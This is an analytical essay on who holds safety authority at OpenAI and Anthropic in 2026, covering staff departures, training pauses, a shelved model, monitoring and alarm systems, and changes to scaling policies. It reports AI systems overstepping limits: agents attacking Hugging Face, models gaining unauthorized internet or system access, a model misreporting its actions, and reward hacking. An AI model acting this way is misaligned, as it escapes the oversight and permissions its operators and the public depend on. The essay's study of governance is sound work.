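In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the former head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Jain took over safety systems on an interim basis under Glaese, and Heidecke told staff he was leaving, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which summarized Wired's reporting. Stan noted that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

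Chen said the reason was that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner after training, which had made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. He told Wired that safety staff needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The case for the merger is strong because much of what makes a model safe or dangerous happens during training. Researchers choose which behaviour to reward, what tools the model can use and how much of its reasoning people can read. A safety team that first sees the finished model can add filters or ask for a delay, but it can't easily undo those choices. In 2026, for example, OpenAI staff had to investigate why people could learn less than before from the written reasoning of Astra-class models. A researcher who works beside the training team is more likely to notice such a change while it can still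 be reversed without much work. Safety staff inside research also hear about plans sooner, and colleagues may take their advice more readily than an outsider's.

The case against the merger starts with the reporting line. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary, points out that Glaese answers to Chen, whose main job is research. An objection from Jain now has to pass two executives who are also responsible for producing better models before it reaches Altman. Either of them can soften it or persuade Jain to drop it, leaving no record of a disagreement. Chen can also decide whether scarce computing power goes to a safety experiment or to training the next model, a kind of decision that reportedly went against Superalignment. Glaese's teams train models to behave well and also help judge whether that training worked.

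Shorter release cycles strengthen the arguments both for and against the merger. They leave less time to repair a model at the end, which makes early safety work more valuable, but they also increase the pressure on anyone who wants to delay a release. The merger will probably improve model design but weaken late objections. A company could get most of the benefits of both arrangements by keeping safety engineers inside research and giving the final testers a separate boss with direct access to the board. OpenAI's advisory group provides part of that separate check, but it can only advise.

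It is too early to judge the merger by results. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month as the merger, before the new structure could have caused or prevented much. OpenAI said in July that it was looking for a permanent head of safety systems. News coverage up to November 2026 names no successor, so Jain still seems to be the interim head. An interim head is in a weak position to oppose the people who will choose the permanent one.

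### Dismissals and a resignation in October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. None of them was an executive, but their case bears on what happens to people who raise objections. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, some of which they had allegedly shared with an outside safety organization. The three denied leaking to the press and said that board members and senior executives had known about their contacts with outside groups.

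Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, as the body responsible for overseeing safety. They argue that if behaviour that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. They believe the resulting fear makes AI less safe, because safety staff see risks before anyone else and need outside experts to help deal with them.

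OpenAI's research leaders replied that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said an investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details, which they regard as a private employment matter.

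Without the details, outsiders can't decide who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing its secrecy rules, partly for safety, because executives who expect leaks will share less with safety staff. But colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong may avoid outside contacts that the rules allow. The outside assessors whom OpenAI brought in that November do not fully solve this problem. Boise State Public Radio reported that Apollo Research, one of the four organizations, must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval.

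David Robinson left by choice. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, most recently as safety transparency lead, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*. In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that his former colleagues were smart and hard-working, but that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

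Robinson's main target was iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems step by step and correcting problems as they appear. A serious argument for the practice is that real use reveals failures no laboratory test would find, and that it is better to find them while models are still weak enough for people to recover. Robinson answered that a method that relies on finding failures also guarantees them, and that they do more harm as models become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a later case in which a model got around limits on its internet access. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants and airports, where layers of backup keep one person's error from causing a disaster.

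OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. That does not answer Robinson's point about timing, since a company can keep improving its safeguards but do so only after each failure. His proposal also has a gap. Engineers know in detail how reactors and aircraft fail, largely from past accidents, but nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI. Robinson partly accepts this and calls for new science alongside the borrowed methods.

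Robinson's responsibility for the launch reports may have given him some control over timing, but he thought the company was moving too fast. He considered staying to fight to change the culture but concluded that the pace of work made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. In his reported criticism, he does not name a launch that he tried to delay.

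### What turnover can prove

Commentators often treat the departures as evidence that OpenAI ignores its safety staff. Gizmodo, for example, listed Heidecke's exit as the latest in a series that began with Superalignment. It described mission alignment as apparently Superalignment's successor, but mission alignment was a small team with a different purpose, so closing it did not end a second attempt at the same research. Fortune (2024) had described earlier departures as important for what they may reveal about OpenAI's caution. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate about risk.

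The departures of safety leaders are weaker evidence than they seem, because other executives also leave OpenAI often. Fortune pointed out that of four leaders photographed in March 2023, only Altman was still actively working there in September 2024. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also lost the head of its applications business to illness and replaced its head of revenue. Safety leaders also have attractive alternatives. Sutskever and Weng both founded companies, and competitors were hiring.

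Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 80 percent of safety executives without influence leave within two years, and 60 percent of those with influence do. An observer who began with even odds should, after one departure, put the chance that the executive lacked influence at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57 percent. Six independent departures would raise the chance that the company gives its safety executives no influence to 85 percent. The real departures count for much less than six independent ones, because several came within weeks of each other in 2026, during one reorganization and before a planned stock market listing.

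The reasons people give for leaving can be more informative than their departures. Leike is the only person in the table whose stated reason was a dispute over the company's priorities, and he described a shortage that others confirmed. The silence of the rest is hard to interpret. Some may have had no complaint, while others had shares to protect or, before OpenAI changed its exit agreements in 2024, had signed promises not to criticize the company.

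Frequent changes can also reduce influence, whatever the cause. A head of preparedness who stays for eight or nine months may see only a few major releases. Each successor has to learn the tests, win the trust of research leaders and discover which objections the chief executive takes seriously. By then, the reporting line may have changed.

In November 2023, a very large number of OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave, which brought their chief executive back within days. No safety leader's individual resignation is known to have reversed a decision at the company. In 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Unlike the 2023 letter, the petition was signed by only a minority of employees, and the workforce was by then much larger.

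## OpenAI: who stopped training and releases in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI paused training, restricted work on one model and shelved another, while competing closely with Anthropic and planning to sell shares to the public. These are among the clearest cases of an AI company putting safety ahead of its schedule. OpenAI explained its technical reasons at some length, but it said much less about who recommended each decision and who made it, mostly using "we" in its announcements.

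| Decision | Dates in 2026 | Trigger | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks after the July break-in at Hugging Face | The break-in and early test results for Astra | Work that met new security rules |
| Restriction of work on Astra | From August 7 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Astra work that met the stricter rules |
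| Hold on the largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Need for more evidence of how the model would behave | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Limits on the release of GPT-6 Astra | From September 3 | Critical rating in cybersecurity | General sale, without the most advanced cyber functions |
| Pause of training and testing of the most capable models | About September 20 to October 1 | A model in training gained internet access | Security testing and repairs |
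| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced September 28 | Poor results on honesty and on staying within permitted limits | GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 |

### The rule for Critical models

Under OpenAI's ordinary procedure, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but OpenAI has not publicly credited it with any of the decisions in the table.

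OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the release of any model with High capability. If the capability is Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. When OpenAI wrote this version of the framework in April 2025, it had not yet decided which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, and it committed to "halt further development" until it had.

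This commitment is the closest thing in the framework to an automatic stop, because nobody has to win an argument about a launch date first. But OpenAI judges whether a model is Critical and whether the new safeguards are adequate. It also asks the advisory group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than that developer. OpenAI's published case for releasing Astra does not rely on this exception.

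In August 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a new power to stop work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Normally someone who wants to stop a project has to persuade the leadership, but after one of these alarms the work stops unless someone can rule out the danger. By November OpenAI also had a control that could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. These powers apply to work in progress and don't let the teams refuse a release.

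OpenAI said in August that it would also change the framework, but it does not seem to have published a new version by the end of November. The August statement describes a new requirement for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. That is weaker than the 2025 text, which makes the group responsible for assessing the safeguards for each deployment the framework covers. The wording may just be loose, but if it is deliberate, the group is no longer guaranteed a role in the process.

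### August: Astra and the training pause

In the first week of August, before OpenAI had announced anything about Astra, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". On August 7, OpenAI said that after internal tests it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about it.

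The trigger therefore came from the staff who test models, although OpenAI has not said what the advisory group recommended. The company also acted earlier than it strictly had to. The framework's halt applies to models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given Astra that rating, though the framework also calls for extra safeguards when a model is forecast to reach that level. Some training and testing of Astra continued, however, under new requirements that OpenAI was still writing, which gave the company more freedom than "halt further development" suggests.

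On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. It did not give the date the pause began. If the pause began in July, before the announcement about Astra, it was probably mainly a response to the break-in, but if it began in August, the test results may have mattered as much.

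The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while staff used smaller runs to study how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no figure. Part of the cost is permanent, because the new monitoring uses computing power whenever the company trains or tests a model with tools. Staff could still use the idle time for smaller runs. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems before other research, a priority that the Superalignment team had reportedly lacked.

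### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On September 1 OpenAI rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. In one, testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, leaving the rest for other safeguards to catch, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59 percent. In another, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would try to break into surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Both models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the difference reflects training rather than filters.

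The release began two days later. OpenAI started with a limited set of organizations and promised access within days to paying ChatGPT users and developers, at the same price as Anthropic's Fable models, according to the blogger Willison (2026). Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions at first. OpenAI warned other customers that the safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. The commercial disadvantages therefore included a more irritating product as well as a later release.

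OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The release came 27 days after the August 7 announcement, but it is hard for outsiders to say how much later that was than planned, because OpenAI had not published a launch date beforehand.

Some outside experts were uneasy about the release. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that Astra seemed to do less of its thinking in writing. OpenAI's case for release relied partly on monitoring that written reasoning, so the criticism applies to one of its safeguards. OpenAI also seems to have missed its own deadline for updating the framework. In 2025 it expected to do this before any model became Critical, but it rated Astra using the old definitions, two weeks after announcing that it still had to revise them.

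### Eleven days in September

In late September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access during training because of a configuration error. This pause covered more of OpenAI's work than the August restrictions on Astra. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

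News reports disagree about the date of the incident and what triggered the pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, and IT之家 to September 20. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, so September 20 is almost certainly right. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) instead links the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization. The incident and the disclosure may both have contributed, because OpenAI was reviewing its models' past activity at the time.

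OpenAI has not named the person who ordered the wider pause. Staff responding to an alert could be expected to stop one training run, but stopping all the most advanced ones would normally need the leadership's approval. Such a costly response to a single configuration error suggests that whoever ordered it also doubted the rest of the containment. Tests during the pause supported that doubt. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI found previously unknown software flaws and other weaknesses in its research systems and repaired them before restarting.

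OpenAI resumed training on October 1, without access to the live internet, but did not announce this until about three weeks later. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The public therefore learned of these only after training had been running again for weeks. NDTV's report does not make clear whether the groups had found them before the restart.

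OpenAI later said it had paused in September despite losing ground to competitors, according to the Ukrainian report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* by РБК-Україна. It probably lost only a little ground, because the pause lasted eleven days and a new model takes months. OpenAI also did not announce that it was withdrawing GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched less than three weeks before the pause.

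### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, with training still paused, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly. The model was more persistent than its predecessor at finishing tasks, but worse at staying within what users had authorized and at accurately telling them what it had done. Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involved a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

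Of all the decisions in the table, this decision has the best evidence that safety staff changed the outcome. OpenAI had planned to release the model in a particular month and abandoned that plan. Beaumont reported that the company acted on concerns its researchers had voiced. However, the evidence doesn't include a document from before the decision. Jain may have recommended shelving the model, or may have explained a choice that Altman or the research leaders had already made. A company has good reason to let its head of safety systems announce such news, whoever made the decision.

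It is also unclear which rule the model failed. The framework's thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, but Jain complained about this model's behaviour. The two are connected because OpenAI requires a report on the risk of misaligned behaviour for any model with High or Critical capabilities. Developers can argue there that the model reliably follows instructions and rarely deceives. If GPT-6.1 Astra had roughly the same cyber abilities as GPT-6 Astra, its poorer results would have weakened that argument. OpenAI has not said whether it reasoned this way or applied a separate standard for product quality.

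The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, 17 to 47 days after the launch planned for October. OpenAI also held its September 29 developer conference without the new model, a day after Anthropic had launched one. But OpenAI kept most of what it had invested. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company planned to reuse the underlying model for further training. By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI lost an upgrade to a flagship less than four weeks old, which was a much smaller loss than the flagship itself would have been.

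### From October to December

By the start of December OpenAI was training and releasing models again, and its staff were debating whether to limit the next ones. It released GPT-6.2 Sol alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, and a version of Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT on November 23. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until the following year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

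On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers can reliably control them. Two days later Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarized Axios interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff at both companies said that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on sale but harder to control in tests. They were discussing whether to keep such models inside the companies or to stop training even more advanced ones. OpenAI confirmed that its safety requirements might delay launches. Neither company announced a general halt to releases at the time, but Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models soon afterwards.

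OpenAI has also proposed that leading developers agree on shared capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. A cautious company would then be less likely to lose sales to a careless one. Until other developers accept the proposal, OpenAI bears the commercial loss alone whenever it pauses. OpenAI said it would rather give up on superintelligent AI than risk humanity losing control of its future, and asked its competitors to adopt the same principle.

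### Three explanations against the dates

Test results best explain why OpenAI released one model and held back another. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days later. The two models had scored differently on staying within their authorized limits, the issue Jain had complained about. The Hugging Face break-in was already public when OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra, so fear of bad publicity alone can't explain the difference. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, while the industry was still under scrutiny, which suggests that it was judging models individually.

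The comparison is imperfect because other things changed during those 25 days. Altman joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, and OpenAI stopped its most advanced training because of the September 20 incident. Either could have made the company less willing to accept a given result. The stakes also differed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have held back such an important product for the same faults.

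Outside pressure is a better explanation for the July and August pauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) placed the training pause after the break-in, which also affected four other services. But the break-in also showed OpenAI's staff that their containment could fail, which would have given them reason to stop even if nobody outside had found out. Pressure from lawmakers is harder to connect to the August decisions. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, described a growing push in Congress for an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but it appeared three days after OpenAI had restricted work on Astra.

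The pressure was more concentrated in late September. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and AI executives were to meet President Trump the day after the GPT-6.1 announcement. The timing was convenient for OpenAI, which could go to Washington having just given up a product. But a company planning an October launch had to decide by about then anyway, so the timing is weak evidence of when or why OpenAI decided.

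The planned listing could have made OpenAI more or less cautious. Investors wanted growth, but another break-in shortly before the listing could have lowered the share price and brought lawsuits. Without knowing when OpenAI postponed the listing, one cannot tell whether it became less cautious afterwards.

Altman's own judgement is the hardest explanation to test, because the procedure gives him or his designate the final decision whatever the reason. He described the August slowdown as keeping an old promise to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He could have said this whether he led the decision or accepted his staff's recommendation. Anthropic, which had disclosed security incidents of its own, said the same month that it would not need to pause its most capable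 models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. So leaders facing similar pressure could take different positions, and Altman probably had a choice.

The most likely account combines the three. The break-in made OpenAI stricter, the tests showed which models fell short, and Altman or his designate agreed to stop. OpenAI announces only the pauses it makes, so the public cannot see how often the leadership refused one. Safety staff may have asked for a four-week pause in August and got two weeks, or objected to GPT-6 Astra and been overruled. OpenAI's framework commits it to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendation on a model's capability level. If OpenAI has followed those rules, its records would show whether the leadership overruled the group in 2026.

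## Anthropic: safety authority held by the founders

Anthropic gives its formal safety post, Responsible Scaling Officer, to one of its founders, whereas OpenAI's safety executives have mostly worked under leaders who could overrule or replace them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and then chief technology officer, held the post until October 2024, when Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, would succeed him. Dario Amodei, the chief executive and also a founder, says the company exists partly to make AI less dangerous. The people who judge whether a model is safe enough therefore also help lead its development.

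### What the officer can do

Kaplan and Amodei jointly approve each Risk Report and the plans that depend on it. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it. Interpretation became more important in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy replaced many specific requirements with general ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" and does not specify who the officer reports to. A chief science officer would normally report to the chief executive, who could then influence the pay and career of the person checking his plans. This probably matters less for Kaplan than for most safety executives, because forcing out a co-founder over a safety objection would alarm staff and investors. But that protection comes from his being a founder, not from the policy, so a successor who was an ordinary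 employee would not have it.

Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it, anonymously or under their own names, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. A complaint about the officer must also go to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation and to update the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public. Anthropic (2026) has also given employees an informal way to ask about a possible violation.

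These channels are for reporting breaches, so they are of little use to an employee who thinks Anthropic is following a bad policy. In the 2025 version, Anthropic also promised a way to raise any issue with the policy, including the overall level of risk. Version 3.0 does not repeat that promise, but under it Anthropic gave ordinary staff access to complete Risk Reports, which would help them form a view. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed this access to at least 200 employees and gave the rest a lightly redacted version, because some of the information had become too sensitive to share with all staff.

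### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both receive every approved Risk Report. The board must consult the Trust before changing the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but it does not need the Trust's agreement. The Trust gained some powers in April 2026. Under the current version of the policy, it can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. It also receives regular briefings on model training and test results.

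The power to demand a review is useful because it lets the Trust get evidence from someone other than the executives who want to go ahead. But the reviewers can only comment, and the policy does not let the Trust order a delay based on their findings. The Trust's main leverage is indirect, since the directors it elects can dismiss the chief executive.

The Trust and the board each have a veto when a Risk Report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers. The policy does not specify who judges whether the reliance is heavy enough. In practice Amodei and Kaplan probably do, which gives them some control over whether the veto applies.

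### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. The company committed to pause development if it could not put the next set in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, if a model needed stronger protection against theft than Anthropic could provide, the company would not train any equally or more capable model until that protection was ready. If temporary measures failed, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

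Version 3.0 requires a delay in only two situations, both involving models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

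A close race in which one competitor is careless fits neither description. The new version also changed the officer's position in several ways.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's main task | Reduce catastrophic risk, mainly through the policy | Implement the policy |
| Power to act alone | Could limit further training of a model just below a threshold | No equivalent |
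| When the board and the Trust learn of a decision to go ahead | Before the company acts on it | Promptly after approval |
| Who must tell the board about serious breaches | The officer | The company |
| If competitors are less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press for regulation | The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on this argument |
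| Who changes the policy | The chief executive and the officer propose, the board approves after consulting the Trust | The same |

On paper, the officer lost more than they gained. The power to limit training on their own may have mattered little by 2026, because it applied only until Anthropic had its third level of safeguards, which was already in place. The later notice to the board matters more, because directors who hear of a decision afterwards may have to ask the company to reverse something it has already begun, rather than to delay it.

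### The reasons and the objections

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops to add safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid. It replaced them with Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, and promised to grade itself openly against those goals.

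The argument against the change is that Anthropic kept its promise to delay mainly for situations in which delay would do little harm to its competitive position. A company with a clear lead can wait without losing it, and one whose competitors are all careful risks less by waiting. The old promise could have stopped Anthropic even when stopping would have let competitors get ahead, which is when a company most needs a rule. If every developer makes its caution depend on the others, each can also cite another as its reason for continuing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

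The timing also gave critics reason to be suspicious. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the danger of misaligned models, but would not by itself have forced a pause. Anthropic was already publishing such reports. Still, the company was getting closer to the capabilities for which its old policy set the strictest requirements.

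The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 moved this exception to the centre of the policy and made the board and the Trust answerable for its use. Admitting in advance that it will not stop alone is arguably more honest than leaving in place a promise the company expects to break. But an explicit promise is embarrassing to break, and Anthropic gave up much of that pressure.

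### Did the officer restrain the change?

Under the 2025 rules, the chief executive and the officer proposed changes to the policy together. Read literally, the rules would have let Kaplan block version 3.0 by refusing to join the proposal. There is no public sign that he objected, and he defended the change in an interview with *Time*, arguing that it would not help anyone if Anthropic alone stopped training models.

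The post therefore seems to have been used to approve the change, not to resist it. Kaplan may still have influenced the details, for example by insisting that the Trust approve reports that rely on competitors' behaviour, but no published draft or memo shows who added that clause. The arrangement has a weakness whatever Kaplan's views were. An officer who sees that the company is about to fail a requirement can ask for a delay or propose a new requirement, and proposing a new one is much easier for an officer who also helps lead research. The board had to approve the change, but Anthropic has not published the Trust's advice.

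### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic interrupted its work several times in 2026 but did not describe any of the interruptions as required by its policy. In April it had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

The summer pauses followed security incidents. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards in an outside company's test environment, which a configuration error had left connected to the internet. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests.

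According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company responded by pausing outside organizations' cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also built a filter that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testing resumed after Anthropic asked testers to seal their environments, check them before each test and monitor the models in real time.

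Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still awaiting human review or a better filter. This pause was narrower than OpenAI's, which had held back its largest planned training run. Anthropic's later pause on the general release of new advanced models was probably more expensive, because it held back products that customers would have paid for.

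The largest known transfer of staff came before the July disclosures. In early April, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

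This effort is the best evidence that people responsible for safety or security changed Anthropic's plans. The company named the team behind it and gave up product work for it before any public embarrassment over the incidents. But the effort also protected Anthropic's own property, since the theft of model weights would be a commercial disaster. It therefore does not show how the company treats risks that fall mainly on outsiders. The effort also largely did not cover outside testing, where the July incidents took place.

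Two earlier decisions concerned the quality of training. In February Anthropic discarded three days of work on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task properly). In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing them faster than the company could check them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Anthropic also admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

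Anthropic has not said whether Kaplan recommended any of these pauses. As a co-founder who runs research, he could have ordered them without using his powers as safety officer, so outsiders cannot tell how much the safety post affected the decisions.

### Amodei's proposal to slow the industry

That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

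Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are much more informative, and he believed that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
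2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law might stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The slowdown depends on other companies and governments, just as most of the delays in version 3.0 depend on competitors. Amodei's position is consistent if a company stopping alone achieves little, but it does not commit Anthropic to slowing down if the others refuse. Sam Altman soon agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

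In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves. He still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He defended Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts responsible practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. As evidence that Anthropic was sincere, he claimed it had several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

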